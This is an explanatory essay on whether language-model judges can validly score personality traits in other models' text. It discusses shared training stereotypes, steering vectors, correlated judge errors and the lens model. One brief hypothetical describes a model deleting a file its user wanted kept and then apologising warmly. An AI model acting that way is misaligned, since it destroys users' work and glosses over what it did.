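# Circularity when language models grade the personality of language models

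## How a language model is used to grade personality

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since about 2022, many researchers have studied what they call the personality of these models. They study whether a model's text comes across as warm, anxious or outgoing, and whether a developer can change that on purpose. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often prompt a second language model to score the text. The *target* is the model under study, or the text it wrote. The *judge* is the model that scores a trait in that text.

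*Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early work and sorts it into three problems: measuring whatever personality a model has of its own, making a model exhibit a chosen personality, and using a model to recognise personality in text. Grading may be circular when researchers have one model exhibit a trait and another recognise it, because both models learned from much the same data what an outgoing or an anxious person sounds like. A high score may show only that the text matches a stereotype the two models share.

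### The Big Five

In psychology a trait is a tendency that runs across many situations, so no single act reveals it. *Measurement*, a textbook chapter by Crump, Price and colleagues, gives the example of a highly extraverted student who is sitting alone with a book. She is still an extravert because she tends to talk, laugh and seek company across a variety of situations.

Psychologists most often describe personality using five traits, known as the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and reliability, extraversion covers sociability and energy, and agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, anger and sadness. Each trait is a continuous scale with a high and a low end, or pole, and most people fall between the two.

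Psychologists usually measure the traits by self-report, in which people answer a questionnaire about themselves. The Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire with 44 items, includes "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others", which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In an observer report, somebody else does the rating. In *Vital personality scores and healthy aging*, mostly best friends, partners and relatives rated the participants on 25 items, among them "Works until a thing is done" for conscientiousness and "Gets nervous easily" for neuroticism. A judge's score is an unusual kind of observer report because it is usually based on a single answer rather than on years of watching the person.

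The five traits came largely from dictionaries. According to the lexical hypothesis, the personality differences that matter to people end up as words in their language, so a researcher can find the main traits by studying those words. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through a dictionary of some 400,000 words and listed 17,953 terms for personality or behaviour. Raymond Cattell later applied factor analysis to people's ratings of their peers. This statistical method groups items whose scores rise and fall together, and he found 16 factors with it. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* recounts that attempts to replicate his study over the next three decades converged on five.

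*Observer Bias* argues that lexical research analyses how descriptive words relate to each other and leaves out actual behaviour. The paper is about biologically based temperament, and it grants that the method may work for studying how people perceive personality. Its objection still bears directly on language models, because they too learn about traits mainly from the words people use for them. *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory* points out that the Big Five rests on lexical studies in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and that large surveys have found validity problems with Big Five questionnaires outside industrialised Western countries.

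### How models come to share data and style

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. The collection includes novels, advice columns, psychology textbooks and personality quizzes, which contain many descriptions of what outgoing or nervous people do. Competing developers draw on the same public web, so their models learn from many of the same descriptions. The exact overlap is hard to establish because most developers do not publish their training data.

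Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and reward the answers that human raters, or other models, prefer. Most developers want roughly the same product, a helpful and even-tempered assistant, and this alone makes their models more similar in style.

Some of the sharing is more direct, because researchers also train models on text generated by other models. Wen and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Mao and colleagues, who used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to generate question-and-answer pairs for teaching models to exhibit particular personalities. A model trained on these pairs learns to express a trait the way GPT-4 portrays it. Overlap is likely to be greatest within a *model family*, a group of models from one developer or lineage that share data, architecture or training methods.

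### The PERSONA pipeline, step by step

Researchers now leave many of the decisions about a trait to models. In *PERSONA*, for example, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to control a model's personality without retraining it. They measured personality with an automated pipeline from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking wrote the test materials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. Newer models have since replaced all three.

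The pipeline starts with a short description of one pole of a Big Five trait. Feng and colleagues use ten poles. They label the low end of openness "consistent" and describe it as a preference for routine, tradition, practicality and proven approaches. At this stage, the researchers still define the trait.

Claude then turns the description into three things:

- five pairs of contrasting instructions, one of each pair telling the target to display the trait and the other telling it to suppress the trait;
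- forty questions meant to bring the trait out, half for building the method and half for testing it;
- a rubric, which tells the judge what to look for.

A language model supplies the meaning of the trait in the instructions, the questions and the rubric. The instructions determine which behaviour counts as displaying the trait, the questions determine which situations are relevant, and the rubric determines what earns points. In the materials that Feng and colleagues print for "consistent", the instruction is to favour traditional and established methods and conventional approaches. The rubric defines consistent behaviour as preferring traditional and conventional approaches and sticking to established methods, so a target that simply obeys the instruction will produce what the rubric rewards. Most of the printed questions ask for advice, such as how a company should update its business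 strategy or how a teacher should plan a curriculum. The answers therefore show what the target recommends to others, which in a person need not match how they live.

Next the target answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Here a second model contributes its own idea of the trait, since Qwen has to turn "prefer conventional approaches" into actual sentences. While it does so, Feng and colleagues record its activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model computes. They average the activations over the answers that express the trait, average them again over the answers that suppress it, and subtract:

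v = mean(h | trait expressed) − mean(h | trait suppressed)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, and v is a direction in those activations that stands for the trait. The researchers can then remove the instructions and steer the model by adding αv to h while it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

GPT-4.1-mini then scores each answer to the held-out questions from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or marks it as a refusal. The rubric defines the trait, but GPT-4.1-mini still has to judge whether a particular sentence about curriculum planning fits the definition. It is therefore the third model whose interpretation of the trait affects the result. For "inventive", the high pole of openness, the average score rose from 42.3 at α = −1 to 96.1 at α = +2, so steering changed the text in a way that GPT-4.1-mini scores as inventive.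 On some other poles, the target model scored above 90 without steering, which left little room for an increase.

Feng and colleagues ran a second test, built on the Big Five Inventory. They considered its self-report items unsuitable for language models, citing evidence that models' self-reports often diverge from their behavior. So they had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rewrite each item as an everyday scenario. The sample scenario for carelessness asks how you would prepare for an important job interview tomorrow morning. The steered target answered, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answer from 1 to 5. The scoring prompt names the trait and the end of the Big Five dimension it represents but doesn't define the trait, so the score depends almost entirely on the judge's own conception of it. The original questionnaire is backed by decades of human data, but those data come from people rating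 themselves on the original items and don't automatically validate a model's scores on rewritten ones.

After the description is written, the only information about the trait from outside the models comes from a check in which three human experts rated 200 answers. The process uses no self-reports or ratings by friends.

In *PERSONA*, similarities between the directions for different traits suggest where the meaning comes from. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, "calm" and "dependable" scored 0.751, and "outgoing" and "careless" scored 0.635, even though the Big Five treats extraversion and conscientiousness as separate dimensions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to "linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes" in the training text. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture because they did not examine the text.

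They also tried replacing Claude with much smaller Qwen models as the writer of the contrasting instructions. They tested this on Llama-3-8B using PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions with a maximum total score of 10. The mean score fell only from 9.60 with Claude to 8.93 with the smallest Qwen. Feng and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It is also roughly what one would expect if models from different developers had learned much the same concept of each trait, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

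### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the evidence on judges comes as correlations. The usual measure is Pearson's r, which compares two lists of scores for the same people or texts:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores of person or text i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. The correlation r is +1 when the two scores rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The formula uses only distances from the average, so a judge that adds twenty points to every text's score has the same r as one that adds none. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores are at the right level.

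Reliability is the consistency of a measure. In an example from the textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, university students filled in a self-esteem questionnaire twice, a week apart. The two sets of scores correlated at +.95, well above the +.80 that psychologists generally accept as good. Inter-rater reliability is a related measure of how similarly different observers score the same people.

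Validity is the extent to which scores represent what they are meant to represent, and a measure can be highly reliable without being valid. The chapter gives the example of someone who believes that the length of the index finger reflects self-esteem, and who measures self-esteem with a ruler. The ruler will give the same lengths next week, and a second researcher with another ruler will get them too, so both consistency over time and inter-rater reliability will be close to perfect. Finger length would still not measure self-esteem, and more measuring with rulers would not expose the mistake. To find it, the researchers would have to compare finger length with something else that should go along with self-esteem, such as answers to an established questionnaire. Psychologists call such an outside variable a criterion.

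The reliability of a language-model judge is easy to check. A researcher can have GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers twice, or have another company's model score them too, and correlate the scores. Validity is harder to check because it requires a criterion, and it is not obvious what that should be when a language model wrote the text. This problem predates the use of judges. In 2024, when most studies still gave models the questionnaires directly, Wen and colleagues found conflicting reports on reliability. One team saw GPT-3.5-turbo respond consistently across 2,500 experimental settings, while others found that changing the order of the answer options changed the answers. Wen and colleagues also concluded that nobody had yet verified that questionnaires designed for people measure anything comparable in a model.

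## The circularity argument, step by step

When a judge gives a text a high score for extraversion, the text may contain *valid expression*, meaning features that track how its author tends to behave across situations. It may also contain only a *stereotyped display*, the features that readers associate with extraverts whether or not they track anything the author does. The argument that judge scores cannot separate the two runs as follows:

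1. The target learned from text what a trait sounds like.
2. The judge learned nearly the same thing.
3. The judge scores a text by how well it matches that conception.
4. The match can be close when valid expression is low.
5. So high scores, and high agreement between judges, do not establish valid expression.

The first two premises and the important part of the third are empirical. The fourth is only that something can happen, so one clear case would establish it, though how often it happens is also an empirical question. The last line is the conclusion.

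### What the target and the judge have learned

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared one model's internal representations of traits with people's impressions of fictional characters. In an online quiz, about 3.4 million volunteers rated characters such as Hermione Granger on scales like cowardly to brave. Two traits counted as close if the same characters scored high on both. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out both poles of 385 traits and subtracted one pole's average activations from the other's, much as in *PERSONA*. The similarities between traits in the human ratings and in the model correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms.

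Geng and colleagues point out that the quiz captures shared impressions of the characters rather than their true dispositions. So the model has learned how people think traits go together. The prompts named famous characters, which may have helped. On 220 traits that allowed a comparison, the correlation was 0.64 without the names and 0.78 with them.

The model's training text also includes diaries, letters and forum posts by people who really are anxious or outgoing, so a model that predicts this text well may have learned how such people write, as well as the stereotypes of them in novels. This is a serious objection to the first premise. It is probably weaker when a researcher instructs a model to "be anxious", because few forum posts are labelled with their writer's neuroticism score, and the instruction connects most easily to text that uses the word "anxious". The link between training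 text and displayed traits is also hard to predict. In *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), further training on different kinds of text shifted a model's trait scores, but a scientific collection with nearly twice as many commands as the others did not make the model more extraverted.

Most of the evidence that judge and target learned nearly the same thing comes from mistakes that models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models'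 mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, correlated at 0.56 on average. This matters for the common precaution of using a judge from another developer. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), for example, used Google's Gemini to judge text from an OpenAI model so that no model would grade itself. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different developers shared about as many errors (0.42) as Gemini models shared with one another (0.40).

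None of these studies measured personality, and two models can make the same mistakes about chemistry without having the same idea of an extravert. Shared errors may also have causes other than shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists shared training as one possible reason, along with literal reading of the rubric, reluctance to award top marks and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between these explanations.

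Hossain and colleagues also report a result that counts against the second premise. The errors of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07. Personality studies often use pairs like this, and *PERSONA* had GPT-4.1-mini judge a small Qwen model. But small models make many mistakes simply because they are less capable, which would lower the correlation even if both models understood every trait the same way. The premise is plausible for personality, but this evidence is indirect. Geng and colleagues expect other models to arrive at the same trait structure as Qwen, but say they have not tested this.

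### How a judge can reward display

The third premise is trivially true in one sense, because any judge, human or machine, has to compare the text with some idea of the trait. The empirical question is whether that idea is a stereotype. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4, to predict human writers' traits from their text. Adding a description of linguistic and psychological cues to the prompt biased the models towards reporting that a trait was present. This is roughly what one would expect from a judge that checks for matching cues, since a longer list gives it more cues to find.

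A newer judge may do more than check for cues. If a text describes what somebody did, a capable model can reason about what that conduct implies, and a rubric built around conduct would make this more likely. This objection gets stronger as models improve, but it applies less to a pipeline like *PERSONA*, where many of the answers are advice and describe little conduct.

Geng and colleagues offer some clear cases for the fourth premise. They fed Qwen the quoted lines of 256 characters it had not played earlier and compared its activations with the 385 trait directions. The resulting profiles usually agreed with human ratings, but only moderately, with a median correlation of 0.33. The failures arose because the characters' speech did not match their personalities. Little John's blunt lines produced a cold, self-interested profile, although people rate him a warm companion. Aladdin's clever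 talk produced a studious, disciplined one. The experiment measured activations instead of prompting a judge for a score, but it shows the gap between speech and character that the premise depends on.

A language model told to show a personality trait is a more extreme case than Little John. It will write like an outgoing person in one conversation and like a shy one in the next, and you can't tell from either text how it behaves when nobody has asked for a trait.

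One objection is that stereotypes usually contain some truth. Most people who sound outgoing probably are, so in ordinary human writing a close match with the stereotype is evidence of personality. This is compatible with the argument, which only assumes that authors sometimes sound different from how they are. That is most likely when they are writing to order. Another objection is that a language model has no life outside its text, so a model that reliably sounds warm is warm. That may be right, but the model would then have to sound warm even in situations that were not designed to bring warmth out.

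### Two replies to the conclusion

Some researchers don't make the claim that the circularity argument rejects. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to estimate the traits that a reader perceives in a model's utterances, and explicitly not the model's "true" personality. For that purpose, the shared stereotype is part of what the researchers want to measure, so the circularity argument is not an objection. It becomes one when somebody cites the scores as evidence of how the model will act.

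The more common reply is that people agree with the judge. Feng and colleagues name "evaluation circularity" as a concern and respond with expert ratings and judges from other developers. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), people rated the warmth and competence of messages written by models, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the traits the models had been told to show. Such agreement rules out the possibility that judge and target rely only on shared signals that people cannot read. It does not settle whether the messages are valid expressions of the traits, because human readers hold the same stereotypes as the models, which learned them from human writing.

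Some of these checks are also easy to pass. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people read 30 pairs of texts and chose the more evil text in each. One agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 28 pairs and the other on 29. But every pair combined a text that GPT-4.1-mini had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70.

### The argument as an equation

The argument is easier to examine with each influence on the score written separately:

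judge score = aV + bS + fF + error

V is the valid expression in the text. S is the *shared component*, the part of judge scores that comes from a conception of the trait that judge and target share. F is a part specific to the judge's model family. The weights on V, S and F are a, b and f. Suppose that V, S, F and the judge scores are standardised, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the parts are independent. The correlation between two judges with the same weights is then the sum of the squared weights on the parts they share, and the correlation between a judge and V is a.

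Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Two judges from the same family share all three parts, so they correlate at 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.89. Judges from different families don't share F, so they correlate at 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. Each judge correlates at only 0.30 with valid expression, but a researcher who saw only the agreement would think these judges were very good.

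Swapping a and b leaves the agreement exactly as it was, although the judges are now excellent:

| Invented case | Same-family judges | Cross-family judges | Judge with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.8, but V and S correlate at 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The last row drops the unrealistic assumption that V and S are independent, since stereotypes are partly accurate. This overlap makes the scores vary more, so they are rescaled to a variance of 1. The judge's correlation with V doubles, while the agreement between judges hardly changes. How well judges track valid expression therefore depends heavily on how far V and S overlap in the texts, and agreement between judges provides very little information about that overlap.

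The choice of a = 0.3 has some empirical support. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the traits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from people's Facebook posts correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with the writers' self-reports. However, a self-report is not the same as V, and these figures can't be used to estimate b or f. The weights would also change with the texts. When a pipeline prompts a target to display a trait in half its answers and suppress it in the other half, most of the variation between answers is likely to be in display, which makes b large.

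Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a general version of the point. They too model the scores of several judges as a sum of the quality researchers want to measure, nuisance factors such as length or formatting, and noise. In a simple case with one quality factor, one nuisance factor and no noise, they show that researchers cannot tell which factor is which, even with unlimited scores, because rotating the two into each other leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Telling them apart requires information from outside the scores.

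One way is to assume an answer, as Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) do in *CARE*. By default, they take the strongest factor the judges share to be true quality. In the first row of the table, that factor would be mostly S. They recognise that the assumption can fail, and suggest using a small set of human-rated examples in such cases.

Shin and Sala instead change the text, adding formatting or cutting redundant words while trying to preserve the content. They have the same judges score both versions, then discount whatever changed the scores. Across 12 datasets, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. The method is harder to apply to personality, because a researcher would have to change stereotyped displays of a trait without changing valid expressions of it. Most people can agree that bullet points don't make an answer truer, but the dispute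 here is over whether signs such as exclamation marks are valid evidence of extraversion.

The equation also helps distinguish circularity from three other faults. Random error varies from one scoring to the next and lowers agreement between judges, whereas the shared component raises it. General leniency raises all scores equally and leaves correlations unchanged. Favouritism is extra credit for related models. In *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini scored its own family about one point in ten higher than judges from other families did.

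### The same problem in search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, can measure a version of this problem. They traditionally paid people to label which documents are relevant to a query, and ranked search systems by those labels. Many now use a language model to label the documents instead. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call it "circularity" when the judge's signal leaks into the systems being evaluated.

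They demonstrated it on 60 systems submitted to a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The judge was UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance. When the original systems were compared in pairs, UMBRELA's grades and the human labels favored different systems in only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, as a developer might do to improve a product, and evaluated the systems again. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and it was only 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human labels.

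The reordering did improve the results by the human labels, so the systems had got better, but the judge had become worse at measuring them. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how researchers check a judge against people, developers then build the judge into their systems because it helps, and the check no longer applies because it covered only the older systems. She illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, which would get a perfect score if researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's own top 20.

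Dietz therefore argues that an evaluation is valid only if the judge is independent of the system, and counts a shared model family, shared prompts and shared training signals as violations. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plainer account of the same spiral, adds that judges from different families still share pretraining text. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns about judging prompts that closely mirror the prompt used to generate the output. The *PERSONA* judging prompt for "consistent" mirrors its generation prompt in this way.

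In search, circularity usually arises when a developer builds the judge into the system. In personality research it can arise without anyone introducing it, because the target and the judge can learn the same stereotypes in pretraining. Human labels are also a better check in search, because relevance depends on what people find useful. They could show that a score of 0.95 should have been about 0.70. A reader's label for extraversion can't correct a judge in the same way, because the reader may recognise extraverted writing without knowing how its author behaves.

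## Valid expression of a trait and recognisable display of it

Egon Brunswik's lens model is a standard way for psychologists to describe how a text can sound extraverted without coming from an extravert. The model applies whenever people use imperfect cues to infer something they cannot observe. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of predicting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall. These cues are fallible because they only make some kinds of weather more likely.

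### The lens model

A lens-model study compares cues with a judgement and with a criterion, the fact the judge is trying to get right. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study in which physicians estimated how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would survive by looking at their biopsy slides. The slides supplied the cues, and the criterion was the number of months each patient actually lived.

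When readers judge personality from text, the cues are features such as how often the writer swears, and the criterion is the writer's trait. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines the three correlations that researchers calculate. Applied to text, they are:

- *cue validity*, the correlation between a feature and the writer's trait;
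- *cue utilisation*, the correlation between the feature and the readers' ratings;
- *achievement*, the correlation between the ratings and the trait, in other words the readers' accuracy.

A feature is part of the valid expression of a trait if its cue validity differs from zero, and part of the recognisable display if its cue utilisation differs from zero. Many features are part of both. A stereotype misleads readers when utilisation is high and validity is low, or when the two have opposite signs.

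All three are correlations across a group of writers, so a cue's validity can change from one group to another. Exclamation marks may correlate with extraversion in emails between friends, but they are very weak evidence of it in emails from a customer-service department that requires everyone to sound cheerful. Readers may still use them as a cue there.

Researchers have to infer utilisation from the ratings when the readers are human, but with a language model they can also look at the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore divides the judge's side of the lens into two steps. The model encodes the text's cues in its activations, then turns those activations into an answer. A judge could give stereotyped scores because it failed to encode better evidence, or because it encoded the evidence but did not use it in the answer.

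### Two hard cases

Suppose an introvert avoids parties and prefers to work alone, but fills her emails with jokes and exclamation marks. Most such emails may well come from outgoing people, so a reader who takes her for an extravert has used a reasonable cue and got the wrong answer. Her emails are a good guide to how she will write the next one, but not to whether she will come to a party.

The opposite case is a conscientious man who pays his bills early and keeps lists, but whose messages are about football and never mention planning. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) explains the psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which divides an accurate judgement into four stages: relevance, availability, detection and utilisation. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, and the judge has to have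 access to it, notice it and interpret it correctly. The man's habits are relevant to his conscientiousness, but they aren't available in his messages. The introvert's exuberance is available and easy to detect, but it isn't relevant to how she behaves elsewhere.

A more capable judge with only the same text would not solve either problem. The right answer about the conscientious man is that his messages don't show how conscientious he is. A scale from 1 to 5 doesn't allow that answer, and a low score would describe his messages more accurately than his character.

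### What writers reveal and what readers use

Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, estimated both validity and utilisation for English by combining 31 samples totalling 85,724 people. The original studies used LIWC, a program that counts words in fixed psychological categories, and collected self-reports, observer reports or both. The 52 categories and five traits gave 260 pairings.

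For each self-reported trait, the strongest correlation with a word category was between 0.08 and 0.14. For observer-reported traits, it was between 0.18 and 0.39. Together, the categories explained an average of 5.1% of the variance in self-reports and 38.5% in observer reports. Only 20 of the 260 pairings of a category with a trait held for both kinds of report, and Koutsoumpis and colleagues call these the "kernel of truth".

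Some examples from the supplement to *The Kernel of Truth* show how the two sides differ. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Word category and trait | Self-report (validity) | Observer report (utilisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words and agreeableness | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| "I" words and emotional stability | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Total number of words and extraversion | 0.03 | 0.31 |
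| Anger words and extraversion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Family words and agreeableness | 0.07 | −0.05 |

Swearing is a valid but very weak cue, since its correlation of −0.10 with self-reported agreeableness accounts for 1% of the variance. The observers' ratings correlated with it much more strongly. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a reader who has only a text must base the rating on something, and the correlation would be just as strong if the reader lowered the rating only slightly for each swear word. But ratings that depend so heavily on weak cues cannot contain much information about the writer. Anger words are a clearer case of error, because observers associated them with extraversion and the self-reports do not support this.

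Family words show the reverse problem. People who rated themselves as agreeable used slightly more of them, yet observers gave slightly lower agreeableness scores to people who used them. The conscientious man's mild messages about football may likewise contain a little evidence of his conscientiousness, though nothing that looks like planning. The words most closely linked to self-reported conscientiousness are ones that conscientious people tend to use less: negative emotion words (−0.12), swear words (−0.11) and anger words (−0.10).

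The lens-model equation shows how much accuracy such cues allow:

achievement = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is the correlation between the trait and the best possible prediction of it from the cues, and Rₛ is the equivalent for the readers' ratings. G measures how closely the readers' weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and C covers any accuracy from outside the listed cues. Taking the square roots of the shares of variance above gives about 0.23 for Rₑ and 0.62 for Rₛ. If readers weighted every category perfectly (G = 1) and noticed nothing else (C = 0), their accuracy would be 0.23 × 0.62, or about 0.14. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that readers who do better than this must be noticing something not captured by word counts.

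Tskhay and Rule (2014), in *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN*, combined studies in which people judged strangers from their writing or their social network profiles. For writing, readers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.30, depending on the trait. Their correlation with the writer's trait was 0.33 for extraversion, with a wide confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.65, but only 0.03 to 0.11 for the other four traits. For agreeableness, ratings correlated at 0.26 between readers but at only 0.03 with the writer's trait. Human readers can therefore agree because they share a conception of a trait, as models do according to the circularity argument.

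Models show signs of the same habit. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared the answers of real survey respondents with the answers models gave when prompted with those respondents' attributes. The models gave too much weight to attributes related in meaning to the question.

The Koutsoumpis meta-analysis has much less observer data than self-report data, with five samples and 1,637 people against 25 samples and about 84,000 people. The interval for swearing and observer-rated agreeableness is wide, from −0.71 to −0.07. With so little observer data, the analysis probably missed some real links, so 20 shared pairings may be an undercount. The percentages include a correction for unreliable questionnaires, and without it they are 3.8% and 24.2%.

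At least two of the five observer samples were speech, which matters for the row on total word count. Word count correlated with self-reported extraversion at about 0.23 in speech, compared with 0.03 in writing. The observers were probably right that extraverts talk more, but length is a poor cue to extraversion in written text. A judge that rates long answers as extraverted could be wrongly applying a cue from speech to writing.

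### Whether self-report is a fair criterion

The low figures may reflect bad self-reports rather than a lack of information in the text, since people don't know themselves very well or flatter themselves. Observer reports also have a built-in advantage. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2026) points out that observers form their ratings from visible and audible cues, so the cues are already part of what researchers are trying to predict. The figure of 38.5% is therefore much more informative about how observers form their ratings than about how far words reveal personality.

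Koutsoumpis and colleagues corrected for random error in the questionnaires, but this does not remove a consistent bias such as self-flattery. If self-reports correlated at only 0.5 with how people really behave, and their errors were unrelated to word use, the strongest cue validities would be between 0.16 and 0.28, twice as high as reported. The word categories would then explain about 20% of the variance in people's real tendencies, which is still only about half of 38.5%. Poor self-reports could therefore account for much of the gap between validity and utilisation, but probably not all of it.

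When self-reports and observer reports disagree, comparing them does not show which is wrong. In the two samples that allowed the comparison, they correlated at only 0.05 to 0.16 on average. Agreement was higher, at 0.21 to 0.41, in the sample with six observers per person than in the much larger sample with one.

The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* recommends collecting all the evidence that might bear on a judgement and accepting that some uncertainty will remain. Tskhay and Rule combined self-reports with informants' ratings where the original studies had both, because they expected the combination to be a better criterion than either alone. Combining them also makes sense for testing judges, because a writer's vanity and a friend's limited view cause different errors, and neither comes from the text that the judge reads.

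### What valid expression would mean for a model

When the author is a language model, it's unclear what should count as the writer's trait. The simplest approach, borrowed from psychology, is to treat a trait as a behavioural tendency. An agreeable model would cooperate and make concessions in many kinds of conversations and tasks, and a warm greeting would be a valid expression of agreeableness only if models that write such greetings also tend to behave that way. On this view, a judge's score can be wrong, and researchers can test it against the model's behaviour.

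The behavioural view does not settle what counts as the author. The same model can play many characters, so the tendency may belong to the model together with a particular set of instructions. The view also needs a criterion, and Big Five questionnaires have proved a poor one.

In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues found that the original items of five of these questionnaires, written for people, did not suitably describe language models, although items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons of models before and after training to follow instructions suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable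 traits. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), the same team had checked models' questionnaire answers against six defining characteristics of personality and found none fully met.

The 3% is a problem for the lens model because cue validity is a correlation across authors. If the authors hardly differ on the trait measure, the features of their texts have almost nothing to correlate with. However, the finding is about models' questionnaire answers, and models could still differ in what they do.

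Other work also suggests the questionnaires are at fault. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to 11 models playing assigned characters. The models answered items on the same trait about as consistently as people do, but their scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used items written for models and found five stable dimensions, including verbosity and guardedness. None had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait, although the largest correlation was 0.53 and 25 models could easily be too few to detect a real relationship. So models may have stable differences that the Big Five describes badly. Even on the new questionnaire, direct questions and scenario questions about the same dimensions ranked the models in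 unrelated orders.

A second view, raised earlier as an objection to the circularity argument, is that a model's personality is nothing more than the display. If so, readers who found a text friendly could not be mistaken about the model's friendliness, and cue validity and cue utilisation would be the same thing. This view is harder to defend for models that also run programs and change files. A model might delete a file that its user wanted to keep and then apologise warmly. If the deletion counts as part of the display, this view becomes the behavioural one, and if it doesn't, the view leaves out the conduct that users have most reason to care about.

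The third option is to claim less about what judges' scores show. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* treats its scores as estimates of perceived expression. In terms of the lens model, it studies utilisation and makes no claim about validity. GPT-5.2 took part in conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. Some prompts asked it to express itself as emotionally or as rationally as possible, and some told it to have a particular trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, scored the results.

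In the English conversations, the requested style accounted for about 41% of the variation in conscientiousness scores, and the instruction to be conscientious accounted for about 7%. Calm, reasoned text sounds conscientious, so this result is easier to explain if the scores measure an impression than if they measure a tendency to be reliable and thorough.

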